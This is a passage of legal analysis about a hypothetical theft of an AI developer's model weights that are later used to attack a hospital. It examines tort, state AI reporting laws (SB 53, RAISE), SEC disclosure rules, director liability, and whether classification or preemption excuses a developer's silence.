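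An English case from 1874, *Gorris v. Scott*, shows how strict the first condition can be. A shipowner broke a law that required pens for animals on board, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep into the sea. Pens would have saved them, but the plaintiff lost because the law was meant to stop disease from spreading.

The family cannot point to a violation of SB 53 between day 10 and day 60, because the developer had nothing to report during that time. The law is more useful to later victims. Suppose the developer learns on day 60 that criminals used its model in the fatal attack, still tells California nothing, and the same criminals attack a second hospital on day 80. Because the danger was continuing, the developer would have had 24 hours to report, until day 61. A patient injured in the second attack could point to a clear violation, but would have to prove that the authorities would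 have passed on a useful warning in the nineteen days between the deadline and the attack.

That patient would also have to belong to the protected class. The best comparison is with statutes that require doctors and teachers to report suspected child abuse. In *Landeros v. Flood* (1976), the California Supreme Court allowed a baby to sue a doctor who had treated her broken leg and sent her home without reporting abuse. She was then injured again. To rely on the reporting statute, she had to prove that the doctor had actually concluded that someone had hurt her deliberately.

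However, the same court rejected a claim under the reporting statute in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997). School officials had allegedly failed to report an administrator's sexual misconduct with students. He moved to another district, where he allegedly molested a thirteen-year-old, Randi W. The court reasoned that the legislature had meant to protect children in the reporting person's care, not every child the same offender might later abuse.

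A patient in a hospital that has never dealt with the developer is much closer to Randi W. than to the baby. The patient could answer that SB 53 has a broader purpose, because its findings describe reports as a way for the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" to threats to the public. That suggests the legislature wanted to prevent injuries as well as collect statistics. New York's equivalent finding mentions only the ability to "monitor effectively".

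The secrecy of the reports weighs against a victim's claim. Both states exempt them from public-records laws and publish only anonymized annual summaries, so the legislatures plainly did not intend the reports to warn strangers. The RAISE Act also expressly creates no private right of action (a right for individuals to sue over violations). A New York judge might see a negligence per se claim as an attempt to get around that clause. SB 53 has no identical clause, but only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties.

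Even if the patient meets both conditions, section 14 supplies a standard of care but does not create a duty, and California courts have often refused to use a statute to establish carelessness where the defendant owed no duty. Section 38 of the Third Restatement, however, allows but does not require a court to recognize a duty in tort based on a statute that requires someone to act for another person's protection. In *Perry v. S.N.* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court refused to make people liable for failing to report child abuse, partly because they owed the children no duty apart from the reporting statute.

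In Europe, the answer varies by country. German law, for example, makes anyone who breaks a protective statute liable to the people it protects, so a German court would have to decide whether the AI Act's reporting duty protects individuals or only informs regulators. The European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier for victims to prove fault and causation in AI cases, but announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal.

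### Does obeying the law protect the developer?

The developer would use the gap in SB 53 as a defense, arguing that the legislature considered stolen weights and chose to require a report only after an injury, so a jury should not demand more.

California law gives this argument some support. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a child became seriously ill after taking aspirin whose warnings his Spanish-speaking mother could not read. The California Supreme Court refused to require a Spanish label, because regulators and legislators had considered which languages to require and chose only English.

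But under the general rule in section 16 of the Third Restatement, obeying a statute is evidence of care and does not rule out negligence. Both AI laws also expressly add to duties under other law without replacing them, and neither limits existing rights or remedies. These clauses make it hard to argue that either legislature meant to settle what a developer must tell strangers. A jury could still give weight to the fact that lawmakers required no earlier report.

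The family could cite the European code as evidence of what careful developers do. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests that the code may indicate the minimum standard of practice that shapes expectations elsewhere. But the developer reported to a federal agency on day 10, sooner than the code would have required, and the code sets no deadline for telling software makers.

### A federal law that disclaims a duty to warn

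The developer might also cite the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to exchange information about attacks. The Act provides that it creates no duty to share such information, or to warn or act after receiving it, and that it does not make a company liable for choosing not to take part.

These clauses limit only what the Act itself creates. If state tort law required the developer to warn software makers, the Act would not remove that duty.

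Other parts of the Act weaken the excuse that warning others could get a developer sued. They protect companies from lawsuits over sharing *cyber threat indicators*, provided that the companies follow the Act's rules on matters such as removing personal information. These indicators include security flaws and descriptions of what an intruder took. A developer could therefore tell a software maker about the stolen weights, and about the flaws the model had found, with some protection from a suit over the message itself, though it would still face the security claim.

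Congress let the Act expire on 30 September 2025 and then revived it for short periods. An extension passed early in 2026 ran only until 30 September of that year. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that a June draft would extend the Act through fiscal 2035. Without a further renewal, the Act would protect only information that companies had shared before it expired. The silence claim does not depend on renewal, because neither clause would defeat it even if the Act were in force.

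### When a promise creates a duty

People who have no duty to help can take one on by starting to help. The US Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse on Chandeleur Island, off Louisiana. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), the owners of damaged cargo claimed that a tug had run aground because the light was out. The US Supreme Court held that once the Coast Guard had led sailors to depend on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

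Section 324A of the Second Restatement extends this idea to third parties. It applies to someone who undertakes to provide a service to another person and should recognize that the service is necessary to protect a third person. If carelessness then causes physical harm, the third person can recover in any one of three situations:

- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The defendant had taken over a duty that the other person owed to the victim.
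- The harm happened because the other person or the victim relied on the undertaking.

Suppose the developer had published a policy promising to notify affected organizations promptly if anyone stole its weights. Courts disagree about whether a promise alone counts as an undertaking or the defendant must have begun to carry it out. Even if a promise is enough, the family's claim still has to fit one of the three situations.

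The argument that the developer increased the risk probably fails, because many courts compare the risk with what it would have been if the defendant had never promised anything. By that measure, a developer that promises a warning and stays silent leaves the hospital no worse off, unless somebody acted on the promise.

The second requires the developer to have taken over someone else's job, which a contract might do but a general policy does not. If the developer had agreed to search a software maker's code for dangerous flaws, and the maker had left that work to it, the developer would have taken over part of the maker's responsibility to its users. Silence about a flaw its model found would then look much more like the dark lighthouse.

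The third situation requires actual reliance: the hospital or the software maker would have to show that it knew of the promise and did less to protect itself as a result, perhaps by postponing a security review. Few hospital administrators read AI companies' safety policies, so a lawyer would have trouble finding one who canceled a precaution because of such a policy. The patient would not need to have known of the promise, since reliance by the hospital or the software maker would be enough if the developer had promised to serve them.

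### What developers have promised

Developers have generally promised less in their published policies than in that imagined one. Seven companies committed at the White House in July 2023 to invest in protecting unreleased weights and to work toward sharing information about attempts to get around safeguards. Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 to prepare internal procedures for a security incident involving weights. Google DeepMind said in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that it aimed to inform government authorities if a model reached a dangerous level of ability and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

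Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to covering a theft, because a stolen hacking model could well pose such a risk. But the company states only an aim, not a firm promise, and the information would go to a government. None of these passages gives a hospital or a software maker reason to expect a warning, so none would be likely to satisfy section 324A.

Companies also revise these policies often, so the family would have to find the version that applied on day 10. SB 53 makes that easier by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks, review them at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within thirty days. Each framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights and how it responds to critical safety incidents. A company could meet the second requirement with procedures that begin only after a death or injury, because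 under the statute a theft of weights isn't a critical safety incident until then.

If the framework promises more, SB 53 also gives that promise some legal force, because a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework. A company that promised to notify software makers of any theft and then failed to do so could therefore be fined even before anyone was hurt. The fine would go to the state, and the rule gives companies a reason to promise less. A victim would mainly gain evidence, since a jury might wonder why the developer had called prompt notice an important precaution and then not given it.

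### False statements about security

A developer that doesn't disclose a theft might still make general statements about its security. If it tells customers on day 30 that its weights are safe, it has made a false statement as well as failing to disclose the theft.

Government agencies can act against such statements. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive business practices. In 2018 it tightened a settlement with Uber after learning that the company had concealed a large data theft for about a year while the commission was already investigating its security. SB 53 and RAISE both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. SB 53's ban applies during the fifty days when the theft itself is not reportable, but the Attorney General would have to connect the statement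 to the law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk.

Consumer law gives individuals only limited claims. Private parties cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act. California's Unfair Competition Law allows private suits, but only by people who have lost money or property, and it provides restitution and court orders instead of damages. A hospital that bought access to the model because of a false security claim might recover some of its subscription fees, but the family of a patient who had bought nothing could not recover under either law.

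The family has a better argument from the other holding in *Randi W.* The officials who had allegedly failed to report the administrator had also written him warm recommendations that did not mention the complaints against him. Randi W. lost on the reporting statute, but the California Supreme Court let her sue over the letters. It held that a person who writes a recommendation must not mislead the reader when doing so would create a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury to others. Randi W. had never seen the letters, but it was enough that the new employer had relied on them.

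This rule would not require a special relationship between the developer and the patient. Suppose that on day 30 the hospital's software maker is deciding how urgently to check its own code and asks the developer whether the model is secure. The developer answers that its weights are well protected, and the software maker postpones the check. If the check would have found the flaw in time to prevent the patient's death, the family has a solid claim based on the developer's half-truth.

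But the court in *Randi W.* left the officials free to say nothing. They could have confirmed the man's employment and declined to recommend him. A developer with good lawyers would likewise refuse to discuss its security, so the rule would give the most protection to the most secretive company.

A large developer that keeps launching frontier models will find it harder to stay completely silent, because SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments with each new one. If the developer in the invented case launched a model on day 40 and described its protections for weights without mentioning the theft, the family could call that description a half-truth too. The family would still need to find a software maker or hospital that had read the document and relaxed its security because of it.

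## What does securities law require a developer to disclose, and for whose benefit?

The investors in the invented case have an advantage over the patient's family because a federal rule expressly requires some companies to tell the public about serious computer intrusions, including the copying of weights from a company's servers. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, wrote the rule for people who trade the company's shares. The rule binds only companies that must file public reports, mainly those listed on a stock exchange, and covers only incidents that matter to investors.

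### Would investors care about the theft?

The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The fact need not have changed the shareholder's decision, but it would have to have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information.

A developer that has just discovered a theft does not know what the thief will do. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) deals with the disclosure of uncertain events. In that case, a company publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger and then agreed to one. The Supreme Court held that the importance of merger talks to investors depends on the probability of the merger and its size relative to the company. Suppose a theft gives a developer worth $100 billion a 20% chance of losing 30% of its value. The expected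 loss is $6 billion, which most investors would want to know about, although the court set no numerical threshold.

Anthropic's conduct suggests that weight theft would matter to its business. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company put off training a new model while it strengthened its defenses against theft. A developer that delayed training to make theft less likely would find it hard to call an actual theft trivial. FireEye's shares also fell about 10% on the evening it announced the loss of its hacking tools.

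The developer can reasonably answer that its customers still have their service, that an intelligence agency is unlikely to compete for them, and that a better model may replace the stolen one within months. These arguments are strongest for a company like Microsoft, which earns most of its money from other products, and much weaker for one that sells little except access to its models.

Danger to strangers is material only if it might cost the company money, for example through lawsuits or new regulation. The theft of a small model that is useful for attacking hospitals could therefore be immaterial to a very large company.

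### Item 1.05, step by step

Listed American companies use Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular reports. Item 1.05 of the form, which the SEC adopted in July 2023, covers cybersecurity incidents.

1. An incident is an unauthorized occurrence on or through the company's information systems that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. Copying weights destroys their confidentiality. Rented cloud servers count as the company's systems.
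2. After discovering an incident, the company must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether it is material.
3. If it is, the company has four business days from that decision, not from the discovery, to file the form.
4. The company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact on the company. If the company does not yet know something, it must admit this and amend the form later.
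5. The company may leave out technical details about its response, systems or vulnerabilities that would get in the way of fixing the problem. The US Attorney General can also approve a delay on national security grounds.

Suppose the developer in the invented case has listed shares and day 10 is a Monday. If the developer takes a week to conclude that the theft is material, it must file by Friday, day 21, which is 39 days before the attack on the hospital.

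When the SEC adopted the rule, it anticipated that a company might put off the decision to gain time, and gave the example of a board committee that postpones a meeting beyond the time it would normally take to convene. It also said that a company may know enough to decide before it has all the facts if an incident affects its "crown jewels". The weights of a flagship model plainly fit that description, so a developer still deliberating on day 60 would have little excuse.

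In April 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 or narrow it considerably, according to freewritings.law. In the letter, published by SIFMA (2026), one of the five, they favor letting companies decide what to disclose under long-standing standards of materiality. A common complaint is that criminals can exploit the rule's deadline. In November 2023, before the rule took effect, a ransomware gang reported one of its victims to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack. As of early December 2026, the SEC had apparently not proposed to drop the rule.

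Without it, American law would have no general requirement to announce a theft promptly. The European Union has one in its Market Abuse Regulation, which requires companies with listed securities to publish information as soon as possible if it is likely to affect the securities' prices significantly. The regulation allows delay only in limited circumstances.

### Which developers does the rule cover?

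Until mid-2026, several leading developers were private and had no duty to file Form 8-K. Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta and Microsoft have been public for years. SpaceX, which The Jerusalem Post identifies as the parent of xAI, the maker of Grok, went public in June, and Anthropic did so on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX raised $75 billion and Anthropic $81.3 billion.

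OpenAI is the main exception. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026), in June it took a first step toward selling shares to the public, but it still appeared private in early December. If an intruder had copied OpenAI's weights that month, Item 1.05 would not have required the company to tell anyone.

### When silence becomes a half-truth

If a listed developer ignores Item 1.05, the SEC can take action against it. Investors have a harder time because they usually sue under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, and the SEC has specified that failing to file an Item 1.05 report does not by itself violate that rule.

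The Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) creates a more general obstacle. Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil, and its shares fell 41% when it announced that customers were leaving. Investors complained that it had not discussed an international shipping rule that was about to reduce demand for high-sulfur fuel, although SEC rules require companies to describe known trends. The court held unanimously that a pure omission cannot support a private suit for misleading statements under Rule 10b-5(b), even if the company had a duty to disclose. Investors must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a misleading statement to the child telling them he had dessert.

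Listed companies, however, make many statements, including long lists of risks. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the federal appeals court for California and other western states considered a software bug that had exposed the private data of up to 500,000 users of the Google+ social network. Google discovered the bug in March 2018. According to the complaint, its legal and policy staff warned executives in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators, and the company kept quiet. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk warnings had not materially changed. The court let investors sue over those reports because a warning that something might happen can mislead people if it has already happened. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

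The same appeals court went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned investors that someone might misuse its users' data, although it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The company argued that the misuse had not yet hurt its business when it gave the warning. The court held, over a partial dissent, that the warning could still be misleading because it presented the misuse itself as hypothetical. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it.

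Suppose the developer files a quarterly report on day 40 and repeats an old warning that "our weights could be stolen". In California, investors would have a strong argument that the warning is a half-truth. They would also have to show that the company knew the warning was misleading or was reckless about whether it was, and the fact that the company had known about the theft for thirty days would help them show this.

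The developer could reply that it was warning about future thefts. That reply would be stronger if the developer had written that intruders "have gained access to our systems and may do so again", though readers still would not learn that the flagship model had been stolen. Courts elsewhere may also be more lenient. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), a federal appeals court in Ohio doubted that investors infer anything about a company's present condition from a warning about future harm.

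The developer could avoid the half-truth by omitting the warning, since *Macquarie* bars a private suit over the omission. As in *Randi W.*, a company may be safer if it says nothing. It may also soon have fewer reports to file. Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026) describes a proposal to let companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Most other disclosure rules would stay the same, but both of Alphabet's disputed statements were in quarterly reports.

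### How the SolarWinds case ended

The SEC's most ambitious case about cybersecurity disclosures ended with no penalty. In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds, the software company whose hacked product FireEye had exposed, and its head of security, Timothy Brown. It alleged that they had exaggerated the company's defenses and played down known weaknesses.

Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds in July 2024. He found the company's risk warnings adequate because they described the danger in severe terms, and he rejected the SEC's claims about the company's first announcements of the hack. He let the SEC proceed with its claims about a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which made specific and allegedly false assertions about passwords and access controls. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025 and said the decision did not necessarily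 reflect its position on any other case.

This should give AI developers only limited comfort, because the surviving claim concerned the kind of statement they publish about how they protect their weights. In October 2024, the SEC also settled with four companies affected by the same hackers. Unisys paid $4 million after describing the risk of intrusions as hypothetical when it knew of two. Mimecast paid $990,000, partly because it had not disclosed what kind of code the hackers had taken. By that standard, a developer that admitted losing "proprietary files" without revealing that they were its best model would risk a similar penalty. However, two of the five commissioners dissented, and the SEC's decision to abandon the SolarWinds case suggests that it has become more cautious.

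### Private companies and prospectuses

Rule 10b-5 also covers unlisted shares. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with fraud for raising more than $700 million through false claims about its technology. A private developer that sells shares on day 40 therefore cannot tell buyers that its weights are secure. Its duty is stronger if it buys shares back from its employees, because a company trading in its own shares must generally either disclose material facts that the other side does not know or refrain from trading.

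The duty to disclose becomes much stricter when a company first offers shares to the public. The company must file a registration statement that includes a *prospectus*, which describes the company to buyers. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to avoid misleading them. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive, and the Supreme Court noted in *Macquarie* that a pure omission can be enough.

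A developer that omitted a known theft of its flagship model would face a high risk of liability, because the rules require a company to describe its material risks. It must also correct the registration statement if it discovers the theft after filing but before the statement takes effect. Anthropic (2026) announced its public filing on 26 October, more than three weeks before its shares began trading, and said it could not yet sell them. A company that found an intruder during such a period would have to amend the filing or postpone the sale.

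Investors look for omissions. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports a complaint by SOC Investment Group that SpaceX had not mentioned a social media post in which Elon Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Hiding the theft of model weights would give investors a far more serious complaint.

But section 11 limits damages by the offering price. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and they opened at $111.50. Suppose a developer with the same prices turned out to have hidden a theft, and an investor who had paid $111.50 sold at $90. That investor would get nothing under section 11, because $90 is more than the $83 offering price. To recover the $21.50 loss, the investor would have to prove fraud under Rule 10b-5.

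### What the patient's family gets

A securities suit cannot compensate the patient's family for the death. Under *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), only people who bought or sold the securities can sue under Rule 10b-5, which excludes even some of the developer's own shareholders. Suppose the misleading report comes out on day 40, and the share price drops from $100 to $85 when the theft becomes public on day 90. Someone who bought at $100 on day 50 and still held the shares could claim up to $15 per share if the theft explained the whole drop. Someone who bought on day 5 could claim nothing, because they bought before the misleading report came out.

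Investors can also prove more easily than the hospital that they relied on what the developer said. *Basic* lets them presume that the market price reflected the developer's public statements, so they need not have read those statements.

The family could argue that a missed Form 8-K was negligence per se, but as with the sheep owner's claim in *Gorris v. Scott*, the rule was meant to prevent a different kind of harm. The SEC requires the filing to protect investors from bad information, rather than to protect patients from criminals.

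Filing on time might not have saved the patient either. The developer could have satisfied Item 1.05 by disclosing that an intruder had copied the weights of a named model and that it expected to lose some business. It would not have had to name the hospital's software or describe any flaw. RSA's first notice in 2011 was similarly vague. The developer's filing would still have had some value, because a software maker that saw it on day 21 could have asked the developer for details.

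Investors might also compete with the family for the developer's money. If the developer goes bankrupt, federal law puts shareholders' fraud claims behind those of ordinary creditors, including injured people. But the family may spend years proving causation, and investors who settle before the bankruptcy will probably keep what they received.

### Filings as evidence

Securities law helps the family mainly through the information it makes public. A filing would alert the hospital's investigators to look for signs of the stolen model. If the developer disclosed the date it discovered the theft, the family could also argue that its silence after that date was careless.

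Deciding whether the theft is material can also create evidence. Executives have to consider how likely it is that somebody will use the model to cause harm and that victims will sue. The family can use a document that records a high risk to show that the executives foresaw an attack. If the executives record a low risk, they will need a reason that fits the company's own safety tests. However, some of these documents will be confidential communications with lawyers, which the family may never see.

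Risk warnings can help the family even if they are not misleading. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk warnings in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's statement that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" using AI to find vulnerabilities. Such a statement makes it even harder for a company to argue that an attack was unforeseeable. Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which supports the worry that victims of a very large attack would go unpaid.

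### Suing the directors

Shareholders can also claim that the directors failed to supervise the company. In *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court explained that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them to serious problems. Directors can be liable if they make no such effort or knowingly ignore its warnings. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, so most of these claims fail.

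*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an exception. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, and the complaint alleged that the board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was essential to an ice cream company. By the same reasoning, the directors of an AI company should have some way to learn of threats to its weights.

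Delaware judges have been less receptive to shareholder claims against directors when the harm came from hackers. In 2022, the state's Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against SolarWinds' directors. The board had monitored cybersecurity poorly, but the shareholders had not shown bad faith, and the court stressed that the directors had not allowed the company to break the law. But if directors learned on day 12 that a theft was material and agreed not to file a Form 8-K, shareholders could accuse them of knowingly breaking the law, which Delaware courts treat as bad faith.

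Any money from such a suit normally goes to the company. The suit would give directors a personal reason to insist on disclosure, but it would help the family only if it led to a useful warning or left the company better able to pay. Delaware law also does not govern every developer. SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, and Microsoft is a Washington State corporation.

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Under Delaware's statute, the directors owe no duty to those people, who would seem to include a hospital patient. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing, and at a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

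## Can the government forbid the warning, and does that excuse the developer?

Suppose the agency the developer called on day 10 says the theft is now secret. If federal law forbids a warning, the family's claim over the developer's silence may fail, because a state court cannot make a company pay for obeying federal law. But officials can ask a company to withhold more than they can legally order it to. A ban on revealing one fact may also leave the developer free to reveal others that would help a hospital.

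### What the government can classify

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) contains the general rules for classified information. It was apparently still in force in September 2026, when the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* described classification as almost entirely a matter of executive order and linked to this one. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

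1. The official has classification authority, which belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and people to whom they have delegated it in writing.
2. The federal government owns or controls the information, or the information was produced by the government or on its behalf.
3. It falls into one of eight categories, such as intelligence sources or the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security.
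4. The official can describe damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

The theft of a powerful hacking model could easily damage national security, and it would probably fit one of the categories. Ownership is the difficulty, because the developer made the log entries that revealed the theft, on its own computers and for its own purposes. The agency can classify its own file on the case and anything it adds, such as the thief's name. But telling the government about the theft does not take away the developer's right to repeat what it already knew.

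The agency might reply that it controls the information once it holds a copy. A judge would be unlikely to accept that argument, because it would let officials silence anyone who reported a crime to them.

An agency employee may still stamp the developer's report "Secret." According to the Knight Institute, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions in 2017, the last year with government-wide data, and 49 million derivative ones, in which staff carried an existing classification into a new document. A stamp on the agency's copy does not apply to the developer's original, although a cautious company lawyer might act as if it did.

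The order also forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking or administrative error, or to spare a person, organization or agency embarrassment. They therefore may not classify a theft to protect the developer's reputation, or their own if they ignored an earlier warning. The family could not enforce this limit directly, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. An agency that wanted to avoid embarrassment could usually also give a respectable reason for classifying the information.

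### Secrets that come from the government

The developer is in a different position if it learns of the theft from the government. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to partner with willing companies to protect advanced AI, which may include sharing threat intelligence. Suppose an intelligence agency sees the weights on a foreign server and tells three of the developer's employees. The government produced that information and can classify it. The employees would then ordinarily need a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know before they could hear it.

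Some knowledge of the model's abilities may be secret too. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to share the results with developers as appropriate. A developer might then hold a classified assessment of its stolen model, but it could still describe its own tests of the same abilities.

Governments also hold copies of commercial models. In January 2025, the Los Alamos National Laboratory announced an agreement to run OpenAI's models on Venado, a supercomputer it planned to move to a classified network. By August, Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on that network for research on subjects such as the aging of plutonium (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) mentions agreements with eight AI companies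 to put their products on the military's classified networks.

If an intruder copied weights from one of those networks, the theft would expose a weakness in a government system, and officials could classify information about the theft even though the company still owned the model. If the intruder took identical weights from the company's commercial servers, the government's copy would make little difference to whether officials could classify that information.

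A developer with government contracts could also have to delay its warning. Under the classification order, a contractor that produces information it believes needs classification must protect it and send it to the right agency, which has 30 days to decide. A developer that did this on day 10 could say it had to wait until day 40. Unless the agency then classified the information, the developer would still have had 20 days to warn someone before the attack on the hospital.

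### Agreements and criminal penalties

An executive order mainly instructs the government's own staff. Private companies and their employees also face agreements they have signed and criminal statutes.

The agreements can be strict. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former CIA officer published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had promised. The government did not claim in the case that the book revealed classified information, but the Supreme Court still made him surrender his profits. An employee who has attended a secret briefing may therefore need approval to disclose even unclassified information, depending on the agreement's terms.

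Under the Espionage Act, anyone who willfully gives "information relating to the national defense" to a person not entitled to it can go to prison for up to ten years. Because the main provisions do not require the information to be classified, they could in theory cover the developer's own logs. Judge Learned Hand read the law more narrowly in *United States v. Heine* (1945). He reversed the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry, because the information came from sources that the armed forces had never tried to keep secret. A developer's warning to a software maker about a flaw, given so that the maker can fix it, resembles espionage even less. The risk is greater if the warning reveals how the government intercepted the thief's messages, because a separate statute makes it a crime to disclose classified communications intelligence.

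Congress has sometimes restricted information that private people produced. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret even if the government has no property interest in it. Breaking the order can bring two years in prison, though an inventor who obeys can claim compensation. But such an order covers an invention in a patent application, so it might stop the developer from publishing a new training method but would not ordinarily stop it from revealing that a thief had copied its files.

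The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is even stricter. Its category of *Restricted Data* includes all data about nuclear weapon design unless the government has declassified it, and the usual view is that this applies as soon as anyone writes the data down. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, although its author said he had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the ban was constitutional.

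If a weapons laboratory trained a model on nuclear designs, the weights might well contain Restricted Data, and a warning that described those designs could be a crime. But a flaw in hospital software has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and neither does the mere fact that a theft occurred.

Congress has apparently passed no comparable law for stolen AI models. If the government asked a court to block the developer's warning without such a law, the developer could cite *New York Times v. United States* (1971). In that case, the Supreme Court let newspapers keep printing a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a ban imposed before publication.

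### Orders and requests

Officials who lack the power to forbid a warning may ask for silence instead. An FBI agent who says that an announcement would ruin an investigation may be right, but the agent's opinion has no legal force. Even a gag order may be narrow. For example, a court can forbid an internet company from revealing that investigators have demanded a customer's records, but the order does not stop the company from discussing a break-in to its own computers.

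Legislatures sometimes give an official's request legal effect. California's data-breach statute lets a company postpone telling people that their personal information was stolen if a law enforcement agency determines that notice would impede a criminal investigation. The developer could cite this as evidence that waiting for the police is reasonable. The family would answer that the legislature wrote the exception for one kind of notice and that the delay is supposed to end once notice would no longer endanger the investigation.

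A company that sells to the government may find it hard to refuse a request to stay silent. The White House's memorandum on national security AI tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Those policies do not mention keeping thefts quiet, but an executive with a large military contract might worry that an agency would read them broadly. Fear of losing business can explain why a company stays silent, but it does not legally require the company to do so.

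### When obeying both laws is impossible

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call *preemption*. One kind of conflict arises when a company cannot obey both laws. The Supreme Court accepted in *Old Dominion Branch v. Austin* (1974) that a valid executive order can preempt state law, so it probably would not matter that Congress did not write the classification rules.

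Two cases about drug labels show when it counts as legally impossible for a company to strengthen a warning. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a clinic injected Diana Levine with the anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The drug got into an artery, and she lost her forearm. A jury found that the label should have contained a stronger warning about that method of injection. Wyeth argued that federal regulators had approved the label, but a regulation let the company strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards. The Supreme Court therefore let Levine keep her award.

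In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), two women developed a severe movement disorder after taking generic versions of a drug. Federal rules required the generic labels to match the brand-name label, so the makers could not add a warning on their own, though they could have asked regulators to change the label for everyone. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the women's claims still failed, because the test was whether the makers could act independently, without the government's special permission.

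A developer that finds the theft in its own logs resembles Wyeth, because it can warn first and discuss the matter with officials later. If it knows of the theft only from a secret briefing, it is more like the generic drug makers.

*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) helps the family against a developer that was merely asked not to warn. The Supreme Court explained that a drug maker relying on regulators' opposition to a warning must show that it fully informed the regulators and that they said they would not approve the warning. The regulators must also have acted with authority from Congress. By the same reasoning, a telephone call from an official who had no power to forbid the warning would not make it impossible for the developer to warn.

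### Warning people without revealing the secret

Even a valid classification order may leave room for a useful warning. Suppose the government has classified both the thief's identity and the fact of the theft. The developer can still run its own model on the hospital's software, find a flaw and report it to the maker. Software makers routinely receive such reports and do not need to know what prompted the search.

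The developer could also report the flaws through the government. Executive Order 14409 called for a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators would voluntarily work together to find and confirm software flaws and distribute fixes. A developer could submit a long list of flaws without mentioning a theft, and if the flaws affected hospitals, the clearinghouse could prioritize the fixes.

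Preemption should defeat the silence claim only to the extent that the claim depends on a warning that federal law forbade. The family would have a stronger argument that the developer never reported the flaw than that it never announced the theft.

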